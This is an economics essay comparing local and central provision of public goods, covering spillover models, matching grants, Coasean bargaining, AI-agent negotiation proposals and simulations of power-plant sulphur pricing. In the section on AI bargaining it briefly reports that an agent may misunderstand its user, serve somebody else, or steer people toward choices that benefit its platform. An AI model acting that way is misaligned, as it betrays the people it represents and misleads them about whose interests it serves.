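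In this setting a uniformity rule can protect people. Suppose a constitution required a legislature controlled by one district to supply the same amount to both. The ruling district would choose either 0.1 or 0.3 for everyone. With κ at 0.2, this rule would be worth about 4.6 percent of income. Besley and Coate suspect that countries have uniform tax codes for a similar reason, since a ruling district that could tax its neighbour separately might take everything. They doubt that a uniformity rule would work for spending, because it is hard to define equal flood defences for a coastal district and a landlocked one.

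The sizes of these losses are only illustrative. With logarithms, a district that gets almost no parks suffers enormously, which makes one-sided rule look especially bad. The two-member legislature with its coin toss also leaves out parties, courts and second chambers, all of which can restrain a ruling group.

### Votes on projects

Lockwood (2002), in *Distributive Politics and the Costs of Centralization*, modelled the legislature in more detail. Each region has one possible project, such as an airport, which the country either builds or does not. All regions share the cost through national taxes. Delegates propose bundles of projects and vote between them two at a time. As in most real legislatures, they then vote on whether to adopt the winning bundle or build nothing.

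Under Lockwood's assumptions, the legislature's choice depends on how each project affects other regions, net of their share of its cost. If any projects leave outsiders better off, the legislature funds only those. If none do, it funds projects in a bare majority of regions, choosing those that burden outsiders least. Within broad limits, a project's value to its own region does not affect the choice.

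Suppose three regions split all costs equally. North's project costs $1 million and is worth $2 million to North. East's costs $2 million and is worth $1.1 million to East. South's costs $3 million and is worth $4 million to South. If there were no spillovers and each council paid for its own project, North and South would build, for a total gain of $2 million. The legislature builds in North and East instead, because those two projects are the cheapest pair and any bundle that included South's would raise taxes in both regions. The total gain is $0.1 million. The vote would go the same way even if South's project were worth $40 million.

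If every project also gives $0.5 million of benefit to each of the other two regions, East's project becomes worth building, since its total value of $2.1 million exceeds its cost. But the legislature now drops it and builds only in North. Each outside region gains $0.5 million from North's project and pays about $0.33 million towards it, so every region prefers it to nothing. North and South then don't need a deal with East, whose project would cost each of them $0.67 million for a benefit of $0.5 million. Stronger spillovers have reduced the number of projects from two to one. The legislature builds all three only when each project gives each outside region more than $1 million.

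In the case with $0.5 million spillovers, a planner who had to build everywhere or nowhere would build all three projects, for a net gain of $4.1 million, compared with $4 million under local choice and $2 million under the legislature. Lockwood notes that a uniform policy can beat both alternatives because a benevolent planner who must treat everyone alike still adds up what the projects are worth to the people who get them.

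Payments between regions could change these results. South would be willing to compensate the others for its airport, but Lockwood's model rules this out by fixing each region's share of taxes. According to Lockwood's survey, when delegates bargain and can compensate each other by taxing regions differently, the incentive to elect unusual representatives also disappears, and central provision becomes fully efficient. Much of what goes wrong in these legislatures therefore comes from having no way to compensate the regions that lose.

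### Whether a centre can know enough

In both political models, the centre chooses badly even though everyone knows what each district wants. Oates's other objection, about local knowledge, has a longer history. In the 1930s the economists Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner argued that a planning board with enough information could run an economy efficiently by setting prices and production targets. Friedrich Hayek replied in 1945, in "The Use of Knowledge in Society", that no board could have that information.

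Hayek argued that much of the knowledge that matters is of "the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipper knows which trucks will travel half empty this week, and a shopkeeper knows what surplus stock could fill a gap in supplies. Such facts are scattered among millions of people, change daily and are often hard to put into words, so the people who know them should make the decisions. Hayek was defending markets, in which individuals decide, so his argument supports local government only as far as a council knows things about its town that a national agency could not learn.

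Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI weakens this case. It can turn know-how that once stayed in people's heads into data that a head office can store and copy, and it can process far more of that data than any human staff. They formalize the argument with a model of a firm, such as a café chain, that has a head office and two local managers.

Each manager can put effort into learning what the neighbourhood likes, but no contract can specify that effort in advance. The reward for it depends on later bargaining with headquarters. A manager who owns the café has more reason to make the effort than one who owns nothing, because the owner can carry on alone if the talks fail.

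Two numbers decide which arrangement is better:

- λ, the coordination multiplier, is how many times more valuable extra effort becomes when headquarters controls both cafés than when it works with only one. It is at least 1.
- α, local autonomy, is the fraction of the value of extra effort that a manager who owns the café could still produce without headquarters. It lies between 0 and 1.

The model divides earnings by averaging what each party adds over every order in which the three could join the business. In this average, a manager's partnership with headquarters has a weight of one-sixth and going it alone has a weight of one-half. Central ownership multiplies the value of the partnership by λ, while local ownership adds the value of going it alone. Managers therefore have more reason to make an effort under central ownership if

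λ/6 > 1/6 + α/2, or λ > 1 + 3α.

If a manager could produce 20 percent of the value alone, central ownership is better when coordination raises the value of effort by more than 60 percent. It may also be better below that level, because headquarters always has more reason to invest when it owns the cafés.

Hayek's argument applies when only the manager can hold the local knowledge. Even if headquarters owns both cafés, they are worth nothing to it without the knowledge of how to run each one. The gain from coordination disappears, and local ownership is better because it encourages managers to learn. Once AI makes the knowledge transferable, the comparison of λ with 1 + 3α applies again.

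Headquarters must also be able to handle all the information. If it can process only K of N cafés, central ownership is better when

λ > (N/K) × [1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)].

With 100 cafés and an α of 0.2, a headquarters needs a λ above 2.4 if it can handle 50 of them, but only above 1.2 if it can handle all 100. Better processing can therefore favour the centre even if the gains from coordination stay the same.

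Some firms moved in this direction long before modern AI. In the 1980s the head office of Mrs. Fields Cookies used software to tell its shops when to mix dough, call in extra staff and hand out free samples. From 1987 Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite, and central managers decided what to stock in each store, so different stores received different goods under central control. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also report that the four largest firms' share of US retail rose from under 15 percent in the 1970s to over 40 percent. That fits their account, but retailers can grow for many reasons other than better information.

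### Forces that favour local decisions

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give several reasons why decisions might stay local. Some knowledge may be hard to turn into data, especially about rare cases with few past examples. Signals take time to travel, so a rover on Mars has to steer itself, however capable the computer on Earth. Even AI agents cannot write contracts that cover every contingency, and some may need authority to act when something unexpected happens. People may also want a human judge or doctor to decide, or pass laws that require one. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect most of these cases to make up a shrinking share of the economy as AI improves.

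In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a reply to their paper, Goldfarb questions which way the knowledge will move. In a franchise, the hard-to-copy skills, such as marketing and managing supply chains, are often at headquarters, while much of the local work is already written down in the franchise manual. AI might therefore spread headquarters' knowledge to local businesses. A restaurant owner could forecast demand and manage stock as well as a large chain does, and would have less need to belong to one. This depends on many people having access to capable AI, which Goldfarb thinks likely if several developers keep competing.

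Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that knowledge can flow from the centre to local units, but they expect the centre to keep its advantage where those units depend heavily on each other. So they disagree with Goldfarb partly about which businesses are typical. Where a café gains little from being run jointly with others, λ is close to 1, which favours the local owner. Access to headquarters' skills also favours the local owner, because it raises α.

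The same could happen with local government. A village deciding how much arsenic to remove from its water now relies on national experts to interpret the medical evidence. If AI gave the council the same expertise cheaply, the national agency would lose one of its advantages. The treatment plant would cost as much as before, but the village could judge for itself whether the benefit was worth $300 a household.

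### From firms to governments

Goldfarb also questions whether a model of the firm supports conclusions about Hayek and command economies. The model does show that one important argument for local control no longer holds if local knowledge becomes transferable, and this applies to a health ministry as much as to a café chain. But the model measures success by total surplus, which a firm can roughly observe as money. Sales figures can't settle residents' disagreements about what their government should try to achieve.

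Demand for public goods is also harder to observe than demand for cookies. A till records what each customer bought and at what price, but nobody buys a unit of clean air or street lighting. People asked what they would pay may have reason to give a false answer, which is Samuelson's problem again. AI might infer what people want from their behaviour, but those inferences would be harder to check than a sales forecast, which can be compared with the next week's sales.

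In the model, managers who own nothing put less effort into learning about their neighbourhood. Similarly, a council that can no longer decide anything has less reason to find out what its residents want, and residents have less reason to attend its meetings. A centre that takes over local decisions may therefore have less local knowledge to draw on, unless it can gather that knowledge directly.

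More information alone would not correct the legislatures in the political models either, because their rulers already know how much the other district wants parks but have no reason to provide them. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig say that the political effects of centralization depend on how accountable those in power are, which their model does not cover. Similarly, a local council that knew exactly how much its smoke harmed the next town would still have no reason to pay for a filter unless the next town could offer something in return.

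## Models in which independent governments correct spillovers themselves

A council that ignores the harm it does to neighbouring areas may act differently if a central government or the neighbours themselves offer it something in return for reducing that harm. In some models, the movement of people or capital gives councils the right incentives without any offer. In each case, local governments still decide what to provide, so a country can deal with spillovers without giving up policies that suit local preferences.

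### Matching grants

Oates's own remedy was the matching grant, in which a central government pays a fixed share of what a local government spends on a particular service. Suppose a town of 1,000 people treats its sewage before releasing it into a river, and another town of the same size lies downstream. Each unit of treatment costs $30,000 a year. Once the town has g units, a little more treatment is worth

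100 − 10g

thousand dollars per unit to the two towns together. The upstream town gets 60 percent of this benefit and the downstream town gets 40 percent. The efficient level is seven units, where the value of more treatment has fallen to its cost. But the upstream council counts only its own residents' share, 60 − 6g, which falls to 30 at five units, so it stops there.

If the central government pays 40 percent of the bill, a unit costs the town $18,000 instead of $30,000. Its residents' share of the marginal benefit falls to $18,000 at seven units, so the town buys seven, two more than before. The two extra units cost $60,000 and are worth $80,000, so the towns together gain $20,000 a year.

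The same grant also works for a town that wants less treatment. If the combined value is 60 − 10g, divided in the same proportions, the council buys one unit without the grant and three, the efficient level, with it. The grant therefore leads both councils to the efficient level without the central government setting a level for either.

Setting the right grant does require knowing the outside share, which depends on what the neighbours want. In the earlier example of two districts with parks, when κ is 0.2, the right grant covers 43 percent of the cost in the low-demand district, whose neighbours are keen on parks, but only 8 percent in the high-demand one. If each district pays the tax for its neighbour's grant, the councils choose the first best, and people are better off by about 0.9 percent of income than under unaided local choice.

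A grant without the matching condition would do much less to increase treatment. Oates (1982), in *The New Federalism*, compares block grants, which local governments can spend as they like within a broad area, to a gift of $100 a month for food. The recipient can use it for food they would have bought anyway and spend the money this frees on something else. Similarly, if the upstream town received a lump sum, another unit of treatment would still cost it $30,000, so it would have little reason to go beyond five units.

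*A New Approach to Evaluating the Welfare Effects of Decentralized Policies* introduces the marginal corrective transfer, the share of funding a federal government should provide so that a locality takes its effects on others into account. In the sewage example it is 0.4, so the central government adds 0.4/0.6, or about 67 cents, to each dollar the town spends. Agrawal and colleagues report estimates for six areas of American policy. The estimate was highest for school education and most negative for the subsidies and tax credits that states use to bid for firms, which implies that the federal government should penalize those incentives. Sometimes the effects on other localities are so large that no finite matching rate is enough, and the central government would have to take over the service.

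Some evidence suggests that matching grants change what governments spend. When Canada capped its matching grants to some provinces, those provinces cut spending in the subsidized categories relative to the other provinces. Local governments can also exploit the grants by reporting other spending under the subsidized heading. Agrawal and colleagues know of no empirical study that measures how much matching grants raise welfare, so the case for the grants still rests mostly on theory.

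### Bargaining between neighbours

The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that people affected by a spillover could settle the matter themselves if bargaining took little time and money. In the sewage example, the two extra units are worth $32,000 to the downstream town and cost the upstream town $12,000 more than its own residents gain. If the downstream town pays the upstream town an amount between those two figures to provide the units, both towns are better off and neither needs a grant.

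The law could instead give the downstream town the right to demand as much treatment as its residents could benefit from. The downstream town would then start by asking for ten units, and the upstream town would pay it to accept seven. The law determines which town pays, but the river ends up equally clean in both cases, provided the payments do not change how much either town values clean water.

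Coase recognized that real bargaining involves transaction costs, which are the costs of finding partners, agreeing terms and enforcing a deal. If lawyers, surveys and water tests cost the two towns more than $20,000 a year, they wipe out the gain from a deal. Private information can also prevent a deal. Only the upstream council knows what the extra treatment really costs, so it may say $40,000 in the hope of a larger payment, and the downstream town may believe it and give up.

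Bargaining becomes harder as more parties join. Suppose ten villages share the downstream benefit and each gains $3,200. Four of them could cover the upstream town's $12,000, so every village has reason to wait for others to pay. If the deal needs everyone's consent instead, perhaps because a pipe must cross all ten villages, any one of them can hold out for most of the gain.

Even a signed agreement between countries may not last, because no court can hold them to it the way a court can hold a town to its promise. *Think Locally, Act Locally* (Ogawa and Wildasin, 2007) points out that greenhouse gases affect every nation, which makes negotiations complex and costly, and cites the deadlock over the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty. Still, governments sometimes agree on common rules, as many have on a global minimum tax for large companies.

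Many French municipalities voluntarily joined groups that shared services, and France later required the rest to join one. Agrawal and colleagues describe research finding that construction then increased in the urban municipalities that had held out, which suggests that they had been blocking housing. Rural holdouts lost services such as libraries, which the new groups moved to larger towns. Municipalities that had joined voluntarily saw no similar effects. Some holdouts were therefore probably harming outsiders, while others were protecting services that their residents used.

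### When people can move

Wellisch (1994), in *Interregional Spillovers in the Presence of Perfect and Imperfect Household Mobility*, found that regional governments supply the efficient amount of a public good with spillovers if people can move freely. The regions need neither a central government nor a negotiated agreement to do this.

In the sewage example, with 1,000 people in each town, the two extra units of treatment cost each upstream resident $12 and benefit each downstream resident by $32. If nobody can move, the upstream council refuses to provide them. If moving is free and people are identical, upstream residents move downstream until life is equally good in both towns. Their departure leaves more land and better-paid work for those who stay upstream, and their arrival has the opposite effect downstream. Because residents of both towns end up equally well off, a council that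 wants the best for its own residents also has to consider the welfare of the other town's.

The downstream town may also choose to pay. A transfer of $22 per person to the upstream town would leave everyone $10 better off than before, and nobody would have a reason to move. *Public Provision and Local Income Tax Competition* (Kuhlmey and Hintermann, 2016) explains that Wellisch's result depends on labour becoming less productive as a region's population grows. A region therefore has an ideal population, and it can discourage people from moving in by using transfers and spillovers to make life better elsewhere.

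This result depends on people moving freely to wherever living standards are higher. If people are attached to their home, the gap in living standards can persist, and the upstream council again gains by ignoring the river. Most countries also restrict immigration, so the model fits towns better than nations. The two-community version that Agrawal and colleagues describe also assumes identical residents, which leaves out the differences in taste that make local choice attractive.

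In the model by Bloch and Zenginobuz, jurisdictions compete for residents, and easier movement weakens the case for local choice. In Wellisch's model, regions have an incentive to make their neighbours better off in order to keep newcomers out. Whether easier movement corrects a spillover or makes matters worse therefore depends on what a government gains or loses when someone arrives.

### When pollution moves with capital

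Ogawa and Wildasin reached a similar result for a model in which capital moves between jurisdictions but people don't. Every unit of capital, such as a factory, emits the same amount of pollution, a, and a fraction β of that pollution reaches every other jurisdiction. Total capital is fixed, so a factory that leaves one place reopens somewhere else.

A government that drives a factory away with a tax removes a units of pollution from its territory, but βa units drift back from the factory's new location. If residents would pay d to avoid one unit of pollution, the best tax per unit of capital is

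t = a(1 − β)d.

This tax ignores harm to anyone outside the jurisdiction, yet it leads factories to locate in the right places. Suppose a factory in East would do $50,000 of damage to East's residents, while one in West would do only $20,000 to West's residents, who mind pollution less. If β is 0.6, the possibilities are as follows.

| Location of the factory | Damage in East | Damage in West | Total damage | Local tax |
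|---|---|---|---|---|
| East | $50,000 | $12,000 | $62,000 | $20,000 |
| West | $30,000 | $20,000 | $50,000 | $8,000 |

Moving the factory from East to West reduces total damage by $12,000, which is also the difference between the taxes. The owner will keep it in East only if it earns at least $12,000 more there, and that is also when it should stay. Neither government has to know how much the other's residents suffer. A third jurisdiction would receive the same pollution from either location, so its losses do not affect where the factory should go.

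The proof requires that every unit of capital pollute equally and that the same fraction of that pollution reach every other jurisdiction. Sewage in a river violates the second condition because it only flows downstream. Ogawa and Wildasin acknowledge this but add that the loss remains small if spillovers are nearly equal. Governments must also be able to raise revenue from a lump-sum tax, so that they can set the capital tax only to control pollution.

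The assumption that the total amount of capital is fixed matters most. Kuhlmey and Hintermann cite later work showing that local taxes are too low if the supply of capital responds to its return. A tax then reduces the total amount of capital as well as moving some of it elsewhere, and the taxing government ignores the benefit to other places from the reduction in pollution.

This limits what the model can show about climate change, although carbon dioxide is the paper's main example of a complete spillover. When β is 1, every government sets its pollution tax at zero. That is efficient in the model because global emissions are fixed along with capital, so moving a factory cannot change them. But the main problem in climate policy is how to reduce total emissions.

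Ogawa and Wildasin suggest that a national authority could set the total amount of pollution and sell permits for it, while local governments taxed or subsidized the permits' use. Under the model's other assumptions, the permits would end up in the right places even if the national authority knew nothing about local preferences, though it would still have to choose the right total. Agrawal and colleagues describe this model and Wellisch's as perhaps "idiosyncratic exceptions" to the general view that spillovers cause inefficiency, which seems fair given how much each has to assume.

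### Bargaining by AI agents

Coase's argument requires less restrictive conditions, but it needs bargaining to be easy, which AI might make possible. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier proposes that everyone have a personal AI agent that negotiates for them according to their preferences. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.

Krier gives the example of a street where a child has asthma. The family's agent sets a high price for diesel fumes, and a delivery truck's agent decides whether to pay the residents or take another route. If a neighbour in labour needs to reach the hospital, the agents drop the price to zero or below. Taxis could likewise pay to drive through a neighbourhood that is now closed to traffic at certain hours, which would allow urgent trips that a ban blocks while still discouraging trivial ones.

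Such deals would also make jurisdictions less important. A family downwind of a power plant in another state could negotiate directly with the plant's owner, and neither state government would need to consider the other's residents. Krier imagines the agents of 10,000 residents forming a coalition almost instantly and naming one price for a factory's extra emissions.

To deal with holdouts, Krier suggests a bargaining club. When a developer wants to build, each homeowner privately enters the lowest payment they would accept, and software combines the answers into one offer. Krier argues that owners would not gain by exaggerating, because everyone receives the same price and an excessive demand might make the deal fail. That is true only if no owner's answer can affect the price. Suppose the price must satisfy the most reluctant of three owners, whose true minimum is $30,000, and the developer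 would pay up to $120,000 in total. If that owner claims $40,000, everyone's payment rises by $10,000 and the project still goes ahead.

Krier would also tax people on the value they claim, so that keeping an exaggerated price is expensive. A group that vetoed a project would have to compensate the people who lost by the veto. These measures could work, but someone must have the power to make unwilling people pay.

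Krier concedes several other limits:

- Agents need computing power, and poorer people may need a public subsidy to have one.
- Society must first decide whether people have a right to pollute or a right to clean air. Krier would start from existing law and leave changes to democratic politics.
- Wealth affects the result. A poor farmer may sell the right to pollute cheaply because they need cash, even if the pollution does great harm.
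- If a company agrees to pay for clean air and then refuses, a court has to enforce the deal. Nobody can enforce a contract against the state itself in the same way.
- Someone planning to release a pathogen is not looking for a bargain. The state has to forbid such acts and prevent them.

Under Krier's proposal, the state would still define rights, run courts and set limits, but private bargaining would replace much of its regulation. The essay gives examples of how this might work, but no formal model or data on whether agents would reach efficient agreements. Researchers have begun to test whether communicating AI agents can manage shared resources.

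Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues are more cautious about the economics in *The Coasean Singularity?*. They agree that AI agents can greatly reduce the costs of searching, negotiating and writing contracts. They also expect agents to make better market designs practical. For example, some matching methods require each person to rank thousands of options, which an agent could do from a description of what the person wants.

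But making actions easier can create new spillovers. If an agent can write a tailored job application with almost no effort, it makes sense for each applicant to send hundreds, and employers then struggle to find the right person. Effort also becomes a weaker signal. A long letter to a council once showed that a resident cared about a planning decision, but it will show much less when an agent can write it. Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to respond with fees and identity checks, which bring back some of the friction that agents removed.

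An agent may also misunderstand its user or serve somebody else. It has more to get wrong when buying a house, which involves dozens of considerations, than when selling one, which is mostly a choice between price and speed. Preferences about a neighbourhood's character are probably closer to the buyer's. An agent supplied by a platform may steer people towards choices that serve the platform. If better bargaining takes more computing power, the richer side in a dispute may also have the stronger negotiator, though Krier expects costs to fall until this hardly matters.

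Shahidi and colleagues leave open whether people would be better off overall. They recall that many economists expected the internet to eliminate price differences between sellers by making search easier, and that it largely failed to. They write about consumer markets, but the lesson probably also applies to negotiations over pollution, because the other side adapts there too.

### Shared goals and free-riding

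Some spillovers affect people only because they care about what happens elsewhere. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) uses the term "moral public good" for something, such as less poverty in distant countries, that many people want to exist for moral reasons. Oates had treated help for the poor similarly, since relief in one state also matters to better-off people in the others. Nobody can be excluded from the benefit, so everyone would like others to pay.

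Forethought, a research group that studies the consequences of advanced AI, considers a future population of 10 billion people with $100 trillion to spend. Each person's utility is

√x + 0.025y + 0.000000000005g.

Here x is what the person spends on basic needs and comforts, y is what they spend on projects that only they value, such as simulations of themselves, and g is total spending by everyone on a shared goal, such as creating flourishing new civilizations. Each person values a dollar spent on the shared goal one five-billionth as much as a dollar spent on their own projects.

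| Who decides | Basics | Private projects | Shared goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person controls everything | $400 | almost $100 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people, no coordination | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people, coordinated | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

Without coordination, each person spends $400 on basics and the rest on private projects, because beyond $400 another dollar of basics is worth less than a dollar of private projects. With coordination, each dollar a person gives brings $10 billion to the shared goal, because everyone else gives a dollar too. That is worth 0.05 to each person, twice as much as a dollar of private projects, so people stop buying private projects and cut their spending on basics to $100.

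The agreement raises each person's utility from 260 to 505. But someone who kept their $10,000 while everyone else contributed would have a utility of about 755, because one missing contribution barely changes the total. The gain from not contributing is therefore larger than the gain from cooperating.

The single decision-maker in the table spends nothing on the shared goal because only one person's preferences count. A central planner who added up everyone's utility would make the same choice as the coordinated population.

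A voluntary assurance contract takes effect only if enough people sign, so nobody risks paying alone. But one mistaken or stubborn refusal ruins the contract if everyone must sign, and a threshold of 90 percent lets people hope to be in the 10 percent who benefit without paying.

Forethought modelled a contract of this kind for 1,000 people who each value a dollar spent on the shared goal at one cent. If at least 900 people sign, each signatory pays $1 and gets a benefit worth $9. But one person's signature decides whether the contract takes effect only when exactly 899 others sign. In the equilibrium, each person signs with a probability of about 89.5 percent, and the contract takes effect about a third of the time.

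Larger groups can do much better or much worse, depending on how much people value the shared goal. With 100 million people who value a dollar for the goal at a tenth of a cent, the contract succeeds 99 percent of the time. If they value it at a thousandth of a cent, the contract succeeds 0.001 percent of the time, although each signatory would still get $900 of benefit for $1.

In this model, finding partners, drafting terms and enforcing the contract already cost nothing, but bargaining still usually fails when people care only a little. Krier's agents would therefore not solve the problem just by making negotiation cheaper. They would do better in many of Krier's own examples, where residents start with a right and the polluter pays them for it. Those residents may hold out for more money, but they have no payment of their own to leave to their neighbours.

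Better technology might make free-riding easier. If agents could predict perfectly who would accept a deal, an organizer could ask only those people and make the contract conditional on all of them accepting. But a person who anticipated this could alter their own mind so that they no longer cared about the shared goal. The organizer would then leave them out, and the others would pay for something that person had originally wanted. If everyone did this, nobody would be left to pay. An organizer could commit in advance to include anyone who had ever cared, but people might then race to change themselves before the organizer made that commitment.

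Forethought therefore favours sharing power widely under one government, or a small number of them, that can tax people and spend the money on goals they vote for. Wide sharing matters because one person has nobody to pool money with. In the example, people would spend nothing on the shared goal unless at least 5 billion of them took part. Taxation matters because it stops people from leaving others to pay, but a minority may have to pay for goals it does not share. Forethought is less certain about multi-round contracts, in which people can see who paid before, and has spent less time looking for one that works.

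The contrast between $0 and $99 trillion also depends on the assumption that private projects never become less valuable as people buy more of them. If their value does fall, one very rich ruler may run out of worthwhile private projects and spend more on shared goals than a large population without coordination would. In several cases Forethought checked, coordinated people still spent the most, but under some preferences a single ruler spends more, because a population has many people's private wants to satisfy first. People today behave more as if they set aside a fixed share of their money for good causes, regardless of what the money achieves. If that continued, neither coordination nor the distribution of power would change how much they gave.

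## Simulations that price both errors

A model can show which of two arrangements is better without showing how much is at stake in a real country. Oates (2001), in *A Reconsideration of Environmental Federalism*, wrote that theory could not settle whether self-interested local standards or uniform national ones do more damage, and called for studies that compare them. Oates knew of only one study that put a money value on uniform standards, and it dealt with drinking water, which has almost no spillovers. Banzhaf and Chupp later valued both errors for sulphur dioxide from American power plants, a pollutant with very large spillovers.

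### What a wrong price costs

Under each policy in the simulation, a government charges power plants a price for every ton of sulphur dioxide they release, and the plants remove any ton that costs less to remove than to release. The first-best price in a state equals the harm that one more ton from that state does to people throughout the country.

Suppose the actual price is too low by e dollars, and let r be the number of extra tons that the state's plants remove when the price rises by $1. The plants then leave about r × e tons in the air that were worth removing. Removing the cheapest of those tons would have brought a net gain of nearly e dollars, and removing the most expensive would have brought almost nothing. The average gain forgone is half of e, so

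loss = ½ r e².

A price that is e dollars too high costs about the same, because plants then spend up to e dollars more to remove a ton than the harm it would have done.

A state that acts alone charges only for harm inside its own borders, so its error is the harm to outsiders. Over all states,

loss under state policies = ½ Σ rᵢ (harm to outsiders from a ton in state i)².

A centre that has to charge one price, p, everywhere makes a different error in each state:

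loss under a uniform price = ½ Σ rᵢ (total harm from a ton in state i − p)².

The best uniform price, p, is the average harm per ton, with each state weighted by its r. If states respond to the price in proportion to how much they pollute, the loss under a uniform price is half the country's total response times the weighted variance of harm per ton across states. As in Oates's comparison, stronger spillovers raise the loss under decentralization, and greater differences between states raise the loss under a uniform price. The formulas also include r, which Oates's comparison leaves out.

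### The power-plant simulation

Banzhaf and Chupp used Haiku, a model of the American electricity industry from the research institute Resources for the Future, to estimate how much each state's plants would cut emissions at different charges on sulphur dioxide. The model divides the country into 13 regions, the year into three seasons and demand into four levels, and calculates the price of electricity in each of the resulting 156 markets. Plants can switch to cleaner fuel or install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from the smoke, and customers use less electricity when it costs more. Banzhaf and Chupp started with a scenario with no pollution controls, then raised the charge in steps from $500 to $6,500 a ton and recorded how far each state's emissions fell.

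A second model, the Tracking and Analysis Framework, calculates the harm from emissions. It uses 11 years of weather data to estimate how much of each state's pollution reaches every other state, and accounts for the chemical reactions that turn the gas into fine particles. It then estimates extra deaths and illnesses, based on the number and ages of the people downwind, and gives them a money value. Deaths account for most of the harm. Each is valued at $2.32 million, less than half the $5.5 million that the EPA used. Harm per ton is constant in the model, so a state's best price does not depend on what its neighbours do.

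The table compares the three policies across 45 states. In a summary for the economics website VoxEU, Banzhaf and Chupp give the benefits as annual figures, net of cleanup costs and relative to no controls.

| Policy | Price per ton | Tons removed | Net benefit | Loss against first best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First best | $1,091 to $6,199 | 18.5 million | $59.7 billion | none |
| Each state for itself | $19 to $4,975 | 10.7 million | $40.9 billion | $18.8 billion (31.5%) |
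| Best uniform price | $3,912 | 18.6 million | $59.6 billion | $114 million (0.2%) |

State control does badly because, on average, only 16 percent of the harm from a state's emissions falls on its own residents. West Virginia accounts for the largest loss, nearly a quarter of the total under state policies. A ton released there does $3,692 of harm, but West Virginians suffer only $102 of it, so the state acting for itself would remove 284,000 tons instead of 1.7 million. California would remove over 99 percent of the right amount on its own, since 80 percent of the harm stays in the state and few people live downwind in Nevada.

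Eight western states, West Virginia and Alabama would be better off if every state set its own price. The other 35 would gain from the uniform price because plants upwind of them would cut their emissions. A uniform price also does better for nitrogen oxides, another pollutant from power plants. It loses 2 percent of the possible benefit, while state policies lose 76 percent.

### Why one price did so well

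A single price loses almost nothing, even though harm per ton is 5.7 times as high in California as in Maine, because neither state has much sulphur dioxide to remove. The first-best policy removes about 7,000 tons in California and 2,600 in Maine, compared with 2.1 million in Illinois. Two-thirds of all the tons it removes are in nine states, including Illinois, North Carolina and West Virginia, where harm per ton ranges only from $3,194 to $4,754. A price of $3,912 is nearly right for all of them. It is far too high for North Dakota, which would remove eight times as much as it should, though that is still a small amount. About two-thirds of the $114 million loss comes from excessive cleaning in nine western and plains states.

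The simple average errors that Banzhaf and Chupp report, $2,592 a ton under state policies and $1,092 under the uniform price, therefore understate the difference between the policies. When states are weighted by the tons they remove under the first best, the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is about $3,400 under state policies and $550 under the uniform price. Because the loss depends on the square of the error, this alone would make the loss nearly 40 times as large under state policies. In the simulation it is 165 times as large, and most of the remaining difference comes from the shape of the cost curves.

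The first tons are cheap to remove, but the cost of removing another ton rises faster and faster, so the last ones are very expensive. Economists call such marginal costs convex. When the price is a few hundred dollars, a small increase leads many plants to remove more. At $3,912, most plants have already done nearly everything they can, so an error of a few hundred dollars hardly changes how much they remove. In the formulas, r is therefore large at the low prices that states choose and small near the uniform price.

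A small example isolates this effect by keeping the errors the same size. Two states have identical plants, which remove 500 tons at a price of $1,000 per ton, 800 at $2,000, 900 at $3,000 and 950 at $4,000. Each ton from the first state does $2,000 of harm and each ton from the second does $4,000, and either way $1,000 of that harm falls on outsiders. The best uniform price is $3,000. If the states set their own prices, the first would charge $1,000 and the second $3,000. Under both arrangements, the price in each state differs from the harm per ton by $1,000.

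| Policy | State | Right price | Actual price | Tons removed | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Low-harm | $2,000 | $3,000 | 100 too many | $50,000 |
| Uniform | High-harm | $4,000 | $3,000 | 50 too few | $25,000 |
| Local | Low-harm | $2,000 | $1,000 | 300 too few | $150,000 |
| Local | High-harm | $4,000 | $3,000 | 50 too few | $25,000 |

The uniform price causes a loss of $75,000, and local choice causes a loss of $175,000. The two losses would be equal if every $1,000 rise in price removed the same number of tons. The centre's loss is smaller because errors do the most damage at low prices. The centre sometimes charges too much and sometimes too little, while states that ignore outsiders always charge too little.

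In an early draft, Banzhaf and Chupp called the general form of this result the "centralization theorem". It holds when the squared errors are equal on average and a state's harm, spillovers and costs are unrelated to one another. The published version, *Fiscal federalism and interjurisdictional externalities* (Banzhaf and Chupp, 2012), adds that local governments have the advantage instead if marginal costs are concave, meaning that marginal cost rises more slowly with each further ton.

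Local policies can work better than a uniform one even when spillovers are large. Oates describes simulations by John List and Charles Mason of a pollutant that crosses borders. In these simulations, local standards could outperform a uniform standard if the jurisdictions differed greatly and initial pollution was not too high.

### Drinking water

A town that serves its own residents well makes almost no local error with drinking water, so the only error left is the one from uniformity. Terry Dinan, Maureen Cropper and Paul Portney estimated that error in 1999 for the radioactive contaminants known as adjusted gross alpha emitters. Their highest estimate was a loss of $774 a year for some households. The figure also appears in the Congressional Budget Office study by Dinan and Tawil, which shows how it arises.

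The EPA had proposed a limit of 15 picocuries of radioactivity per litre. Dinan and Tawil subtracted the cost of treatment from the health benefit of meeting the limit, then compared the result with what each water system would have gained from its own best choice. They deliberately favoured the limit by valuing each avoided cancer at $10 million and assuming that all the radioactivity came from the most dangerous isotope. The table gives their results, in 1986 dollars, for systems that start at 20 picocuries per litre.

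| People served by the system | Effect per household per year |
|---|---|
| 25 to 100 | −$651 |
| 101 to 500 | −$266 |
| 1,001 to 3,300 | −$85 |
| 10,001 to 25,000 | −$55 |
| 50,001 to 75,000 | −$45 |
| 100,001 to 500,000 | $0 |

The loss shrinks as systems grow because of economies of scale. One treatment for river or lake water cost an average of $577 a year per household in the smallest systems and $4 in the largest. The standard has no effect on the one large system in the last row. Dinan and Tawil assumed that this system would treat its water even without the standard, because treatment would leave its households $2 a year better off.

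These losses are severe for the few people who bear them. Of more than 60,000 community water systems, the EPA expected only 123 to exceed the limit. The total loss was about $12 million a year, on a standard that cost $19 million to meet. The loss from the uniform sulphur price is about ten times as large, but it comes to roughly $1 a year for each American household and accompanies an enormous gain.

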